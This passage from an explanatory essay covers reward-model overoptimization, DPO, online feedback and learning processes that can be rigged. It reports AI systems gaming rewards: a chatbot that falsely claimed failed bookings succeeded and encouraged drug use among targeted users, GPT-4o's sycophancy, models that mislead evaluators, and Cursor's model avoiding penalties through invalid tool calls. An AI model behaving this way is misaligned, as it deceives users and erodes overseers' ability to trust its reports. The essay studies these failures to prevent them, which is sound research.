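A developer should therefore let the policy drift further as data accumulates, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling a gain limited by data requires quadrupling that logarithm, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and it fitted very well. Their proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs to compare knows nothing about the quality of the answers, so it describes a single batch. It does not rule out larger gains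 for developers who use each round's results to choose the next comparisons.

### What repeated rounds can repair

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of refreshing the reward model. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the true reward becomes:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is k times the reward from a single round of length d/k, so the formula assumes that every round is as productive as the first. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, one round peaks at a distance of about 4.5 with a true reward of 1.8, and two rounds would peak at a distance of about 9 with a true reward of 3.6. Gao and colleagues presented the assumption as a simplification and suggested testing it.

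Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such a test with AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of the human judge. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the large reward model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a small reward model on these choices and used reinforcement learning to optimize a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

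Each round of refreshing the reward model brought its scores closer to the judge's. After the first round, the judge's scores for policies that drifted far enough collapsed to below zero. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the original model stayed above zero even when they drifted just as far. But the improvements became smaller, and for most methods largely levelled off after three rounds. Some overoptimization remained in every version.

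Keeping all the old comparisons worked better than using only the newest or a sample of constant size. A larger reward model also helped, but the starting point for each new policy mattered even more. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit a reward model. In one such version, the average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the reward model had improved. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's loss of variety after long optimization. Starting partway between old and new policies produced steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst cases.

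Continuing feedback had made such failures temporary in the Atari experiments, but in AlpacaFarm correcting the objective was sometimes not enough, because the policy kept habits it had learned from the earlier objective. A developer who expects to revise a reward model should therefore keep a copy of the policy from before optimization. Bai and colleagues trained new policies each time, which avoids this problem but discards whatever the old policies had learned correctly. The AlpacaFarm models were very small, so larger ones may recover better.

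### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, usually called DPO, starts from the best policy under the drift penalty:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is impractical to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

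r(x, y) = λ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts people's choices from the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels:

P(person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(λ · log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − λ · log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The right-hand side contains only the policy and the starting model, so a developer can train the policy directly to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

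In the earlier example, the careful answer rose from 10% to 45%, and the careless one fell from 90% to 55%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.51 and −0.49. Their difference is 2, and multiplying it by λ = 0.5 gives 1, which is exactly the difference between the two rewards. So an objective remains under DPO, and anyone with both the original and the trained model can calculate the differences in reward that the policy implies. But there is no separate reward model for an engineer to inspect before training the policy or replace afterward.

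DPO also makes it easy to train entirely on a fixed set of comparisons. In the standard version, people compare answers from the starting model once, or the developer downloads an existing dataset, and the policy generates no answers during training. DPO drops the first assumption of the learn-then-maximize picture, a separate objective, but often keeps the assumption that the evidence about what people want is complete at some point.

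Removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve d(α − β log d) also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges the quality of the answers. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

### Fresh answers and fresh judgments

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found a clear advantage for methods that keep sampling from the current policy. Neither the quality of the offline data nor its range of answers was enough to explain the gap. Policies trained offline became better at telling which of two answers people preferred, but worse at writing good answers. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points to a mathematical reason. The KL divergence in the drift penalty is an average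 over the policy's own answers, so measuring it requires new samples. A fixed dataset can't show whether the policy has started to write something the dataset doesn't contain.

The word "online" can mislead because it has two meanings. In the 2019 experiments, it meant that people kept judging new outputs. In much recent work, it means that the policy keeps generating new answers but a fixed reward model scores them. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this second kind in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and varying how often the training system began sampling from the latest version of the policy. A fixed reward model scored answers to everyday requests, and a program checked answers to maths problems.

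| Training method | Answers came from a model updated | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Win rate on everyday requests (AlpacaEval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 training steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

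Fresh answers made a large difference, especially for everyday requests, but updating the model at every step was hardly better than updating it every ten steps. All the versions used the same sources of reward, and the reward model never changed, so the gap can't come from better information about what people want. This kind of loop improves the optimizer without changing the objective.

Some of the advantage of "online" methods may also come from the separate reward model itself, which DPO removed. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared ordinary DPO with a version that first trains a reward model on the same comparisons and then uses it to label the policy's new answers. The second version performed better, even though a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences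 than the comparisons it learned from. The reward model judged new answers more accurately than the DPO policy's implied rewards did, which suggests that preferences are easier to learn in a network that doesn't also have to generate text. Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy on the original answers, using the reward model's estimated probabilities as well as people's yes-or-no choices. This policy performed about as well as the one trained on newly labeled answers and took about 42% less time to train.

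The policy's own answers are also not always the best training material. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that the most useful data changes over the course of training, and notes that some developers start with other models' answers and then switch to the policy's own. But *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns that purely offline data can reinforce bad behaviour already present in the model that wrote it. To avoid this, researchers have proposed about ten versions of DPO that collect new answers. Most collect them in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues recommended in 2019.

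### Automatic checkers and AI judges

It is harder to establish how often leading developers collect new human feedback today. The weekly schedules at Anthropic and Meta date from 2022 and 2023. Wolf and colleagues say repeated rounds are widespread in industry, but the evidence they cite includes Anthropic's 2022 work and the InstructGPT paper, which mostly used a single pass. Recent papers describe the kinds of feedback in use better than they describe company schedules. Lambert describes a general trend towards more optimization, with more algorithms and more varied data.

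The largest change is that much of the reward no longer comes from a model of human preferences. Lanchantin and colleagues write that developers typically use reward models for open-ended requests, and automatic checks for maths, code and other tasks with a verifiable answer. In their maths experiments, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer, treating equivalent forms such as 2/4 and 1/2 as equal. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

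GRPO, which is now widely used to train models that reason at length before answering, turns such scores into updates by comparing several answers to the same question. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

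An automatic check is a hand-written objective, like the rules for winning at chess or Go. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't need updating as the policy changes, because the correct answer to a maths problem stays the same. But designers still have to anticipate loopholes. Lanchantin and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer without any useful reasoning, and proofs because their program couldn't check them. Checks on code can fail too, as when gpt-oss-120b cheated on tests after researchers trained it to do so.

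Developers can combine the two sources. Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model on everyday requests and maths problems together, using the reward model for the requests and the checker for the maths. Averaged across both kinds of task, it did better than models trained on only one kind.

For open-ended requests, AI can also replace the human judge. Rafailov and colleagues describe methods in which people write a rubric, such as one for what makes an answer harmful, and a language model applies it to produce new comparisons. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers ask the model in training to judge its own answers. An AI judge is fast enough to assess new answers throughout training, which would be impractical for people. However, the loop can then turn thousands of times without new information from a person. The people who wrote the rubric have finished their part before training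 starts, unless they read the answers and revise the rubric.

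## When the system can influence the feedback it learns from

The best reason to separate learning from maximizing is that a system cannot change human judgments recorded before it starts acting. If people are still giving feedback while it acts, it may be able to raise its score by changing what they say. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalized this concern mathematically in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They did not object to all feedback during training. Two of them, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, had worked on the Atari experiments in which continuing feedback fixed loopholes that remained when the reward model was frozen.

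### A child who chooses which parent to ask

In the main example, a child is deciding between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The child's career will be worth 10 if the parent says banking and 1 if the parent says medicine, because it is easier to succeed as a banker.

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as any rule that gives P(R | h), the probability that R is the right reward function after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent then chooses its policy by Dewey's formula. Under that formula, the delivery robot welcomed correction because it could not change what the user wanted. Whether the formula works as well for the child depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

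Suppose first that the parents always agree, and that the child thinks either answer equally likely. The right career is then settled before the child says anything, and asking either parent reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there is a rule P(R | μ) that assigns reward functions to possible environments μ, and:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

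The agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

Now suppose that each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss. The chance of banking is 50% whichever parent the child asks. This process is unriggable, which means that the agent cannot change the average reward function it expects to end up with. If e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) · R is the average reward function after history h, then the sum

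Σ_h P(h | past, π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far. But the child can still influence the result. If the mother would say banking and the father medicine, the child's career depends on which of them the child asks, and no fact about the world makes either answer the right one.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father will say medicine. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother. The process is riggable because the child can determine the career by choosing whom to ask, while appearing to learn which one to pursue.

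An agent may even give up reward to rig a process. Suppose asking the mother lowers the score by 1 point whichever career is right. Asking the father is then better by both standards, since a banker would score 10 instead of 9 and a doctor 1 instead of 0. The child still asks the mother, because 9 as a banker beats 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that, as in this example, the best policy is certain to score worse than another policy by every reward function the agent is considering. This never happens with an unriggable process.

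### What an average can hide

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The main theorem is a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history. An agent that maximizes expected reward behaves the same way under both.

When the parents answer independently, the matching process uses strange reward functions. If both parents would say banking, the right reward is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's. If both would say medicine, the weights are swapped, and if they would disagree, it is half of each reward. When the mother says banking, the child thinks the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average of the two corresponding rewards is the banker's reward. This match does not make the choice of parent any less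 arbitrary.

In the more troubling chess example, a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play, and the agent scores 1 if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the rewards but not the colours, so that it scores 1 if its opponent wins instead. The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward for a white win whether or not it presses the switch. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch and loses on purpose.

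Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested a parallel with treatment effects in statistics. An unriggable learning process is like a drug that has no average effect because it helps half its patients and harms the other half equally. An uninfluenceable process is like a drug that has no effect on any patient.

It can be hard to tell which processes are riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an introduction to the 2020 paper, describes an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks one at random and believes the answer, it learns a fact, though perhaps not the one its designers wanted. A more careful AI would accept an answer only when sure it came from the truthful guard. But if that AI finds death easier to deliver and expects the guard to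 say cake, it can avoid asking, or take control of the guard first.

Being uninfluenceable is not enough to protect people either. In a comment on the same introduction, Koen Holtman described an agent that is certain from the start that it should maximize how much its teacher smiles. The agent can't influence its reward function, but it has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

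### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope. An agent cannot influence "the reward written in this envelope an hour ago". It can easily influence the reward that someone will write there in an hour, because it can write one itself. But if its goal is the reward that someone would have written in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on, writing its own message doesn't help. The agent would learn nothing from that message about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

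In general, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and define the right reward in each environment as whatever the agent would have learned by following it:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

The researchers tested this on a small grid. The agent starts between some money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square away, and the mother is two squares away in the opposite direction. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. A standard agent adopts the first answer it hears, and weights the two careers equally if it asks neither parent. A counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so it treats her answer as correct. The researchers also used her answer to measure the true reward for both agents.

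| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent | Score it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Their answers are independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
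| They always agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents will say doctor, the standard agent avoids asking them because it knows what they would say. It also wastes four moves going to ask the mother when it knows she will say banker. The counterfactual agent makes neither mistake, but it has an advantage in the comparison because the same choice of default policy determines both its goal and the measure of success.

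### Does this apply to current training?

When these agents plan, they account for how their actions will affect what they learn. Developers do not usually train language models to do this. A training episode typically ends after one answer or one task. The policy receives its score before next month's reward model exists, so an answer gets no credit for making that reward model more lenient.

This protection weakens as episodes get longer. *MONA* (2025) proves that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. The paper's short-sighted training method limits that incentive to the current step. If a user rates a coding agent several times during a long task, and training rewards the total, the agent can gain by influencing later ratings.

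Short-sighted training can also fail when someone adds a second layer of selection. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a program predict two random numbers, where the best guess for both was zero. If it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. The researchers then trained several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. These programs often did exploit it, although each prediction was scored the same way as before. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made users' interests change earlier and faster. A company that tries several versions of a chatbot on its users and keeps the most popular one is selecting in a similar way.

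### Selecting answers that please

A system can also come to sway its raters without any incentive to change their future judgments. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. People slightly prefer to hear agreement, so the reward model scores agreeing answers 1 and corrections 0. Under the usual drift penalty with λ = 1, the best policy agrees with probability:

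0.2 × e¹ / (0.2 × e¹ + 0.8) ≈ 40%

With a weaker penalty (λ = 0.5), the model agrees 65% of the time. The shift would be small if the starting model almost never agreed, because training would have few agreeing answers to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models have this bias. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, when the researchers sampled several answers and picked the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as they sampled more. It became less common on the other questions, so optimization can also make a model more truthful if the reward model scores correcting replies higher.

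Feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early study found sycophancy in models that had not yet learned from human feedback, but that the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides more direct evidence that training can weaken people's ability to judge a model's answers. Human evaluators assessed answers from a model before and after it learned from feedback. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. They approved more answers after training, but these were not necessarily more correct. Further feedback from the same people would have rewarded the model for misleading them.

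### When users are the judges

User feedback is free and plentiful, but users are easier to exploit than paid raters because the model can learn about them from the conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this danger with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model played the users and rated a chatbot's replies. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings over several rounds, with new conversations each time.

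In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel given the weather. In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use, and some of them rated encouragement highly. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this behavior.

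Conversations in these experiments had only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot did not need long-term plans. In the Atari games, continuing feedback had corrected the agents because annotators usually disliked the exploits when they saw them. These users liked what they saw, so the harmful behaviour became more extreme with further rounds. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble and simulated all the feedback, so the results do not show how often this would happen with real users.

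Their safeguards worked poorly. In the conversations about temptations, mixing in safety examples hardly reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but became more likely to talk users out of making them.

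### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI had a failure of this general kind in ChatGPT. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

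Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The users' approval was a poor check on the new reward, because a model that had learned to please users would do well on a test of whether it pleased them.

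OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update changed several things at once, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings. There is also no sign that the model was planning to influence its future training. But OpenAI's decision to release the model was a second selection step that favoured the same quality as the new reward.

### Live feedback since then

Meta has tested a similar reward on purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji. About 0.1% of messages did. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts increased their frequency by 9.7%, and tripling the weight brought the increase to 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and too much optimization produced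 endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalized the chatbot for proper refusals.

The coding company Cursor has had better results with a much faster loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes retraining the company's model on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

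The model also found ways to avoid bad scores. The training system at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. In both cases the model behaved like the grid agent that asked neither parent, avoiding actions that would produce unfavorable evidence. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

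Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because they are trying to get something done and will notice when it fails. This is plausible for code, which a user can run, but less so for personal advice. A study in *Science*, described by the Chinese news portal Sina in *《科学》重磅：当AI变得谄媚，我们失去了什么？* (2026), found that flattering advice about relationships made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again, so they would probably have rated it highly.

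The problem has persisted as models have improved. Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper about them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

### What each remedy gives up

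Collecting all the feedback before training would stop a model from influencing it, but the model could still learn to flatter people. Shapira and colleagues assume a fixed reward in their calculation, so a preference for agreement in the original judgments is enough to produce flattery. Developers would also lose the chance to make corrections during training, like those that closed loopholes in the Atari games.

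A less drastic option is to get feedback from people the system can't reach. Paid raters who never talk to the model give it little information it could use to target them individually. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who asked a question rates the answer, because that person may share the answer's mistake. But outsiders know less about what the user needed, and Han and colleagues used feedback from users because expert raters may have different priorities. Independent raters also share weaknesses that a model can still exploit.

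Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between separate copies of its environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the simulated news service.

Developers could instead correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with λ = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, equal to the advantage that agreement had. This correction keeps the rest of the feedback, but it requires a program that detects when an answer endorses a false belief, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's errors.

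Counterfactual learning addresses rigging most directly, but it may also give up the most opportunity for people to correct the system. If the right objective is what people would have said with the system switched off, their reactions to what it actually does are only evidence of what they would have said. The annotators who penalized new exploits in Atari were judging behaviour they would never have seen without the agent. A better default policy might include showing people some of the system's behaviour, but the designers would have to choose that policy in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Strictly preventing rigging therefore means getting most of the learning rule right beforehand, which is close to what made the original two-stage plan so difficult.

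Auditing between rounds has the smallest downside, since people can keep correcting the objective and lose only the time spent checking each version. An audit has to look for something the reward doesn't measure. Cursor noticed the excess of clarifying questions because it was tracking how often its model edited code. Someone must also be willing to act on the result. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when users like the new version. At Cursor's pace, people have little time to try each version before its release, so the company has to rely mostly on automatic tests, which find only what someone has thought to measure.
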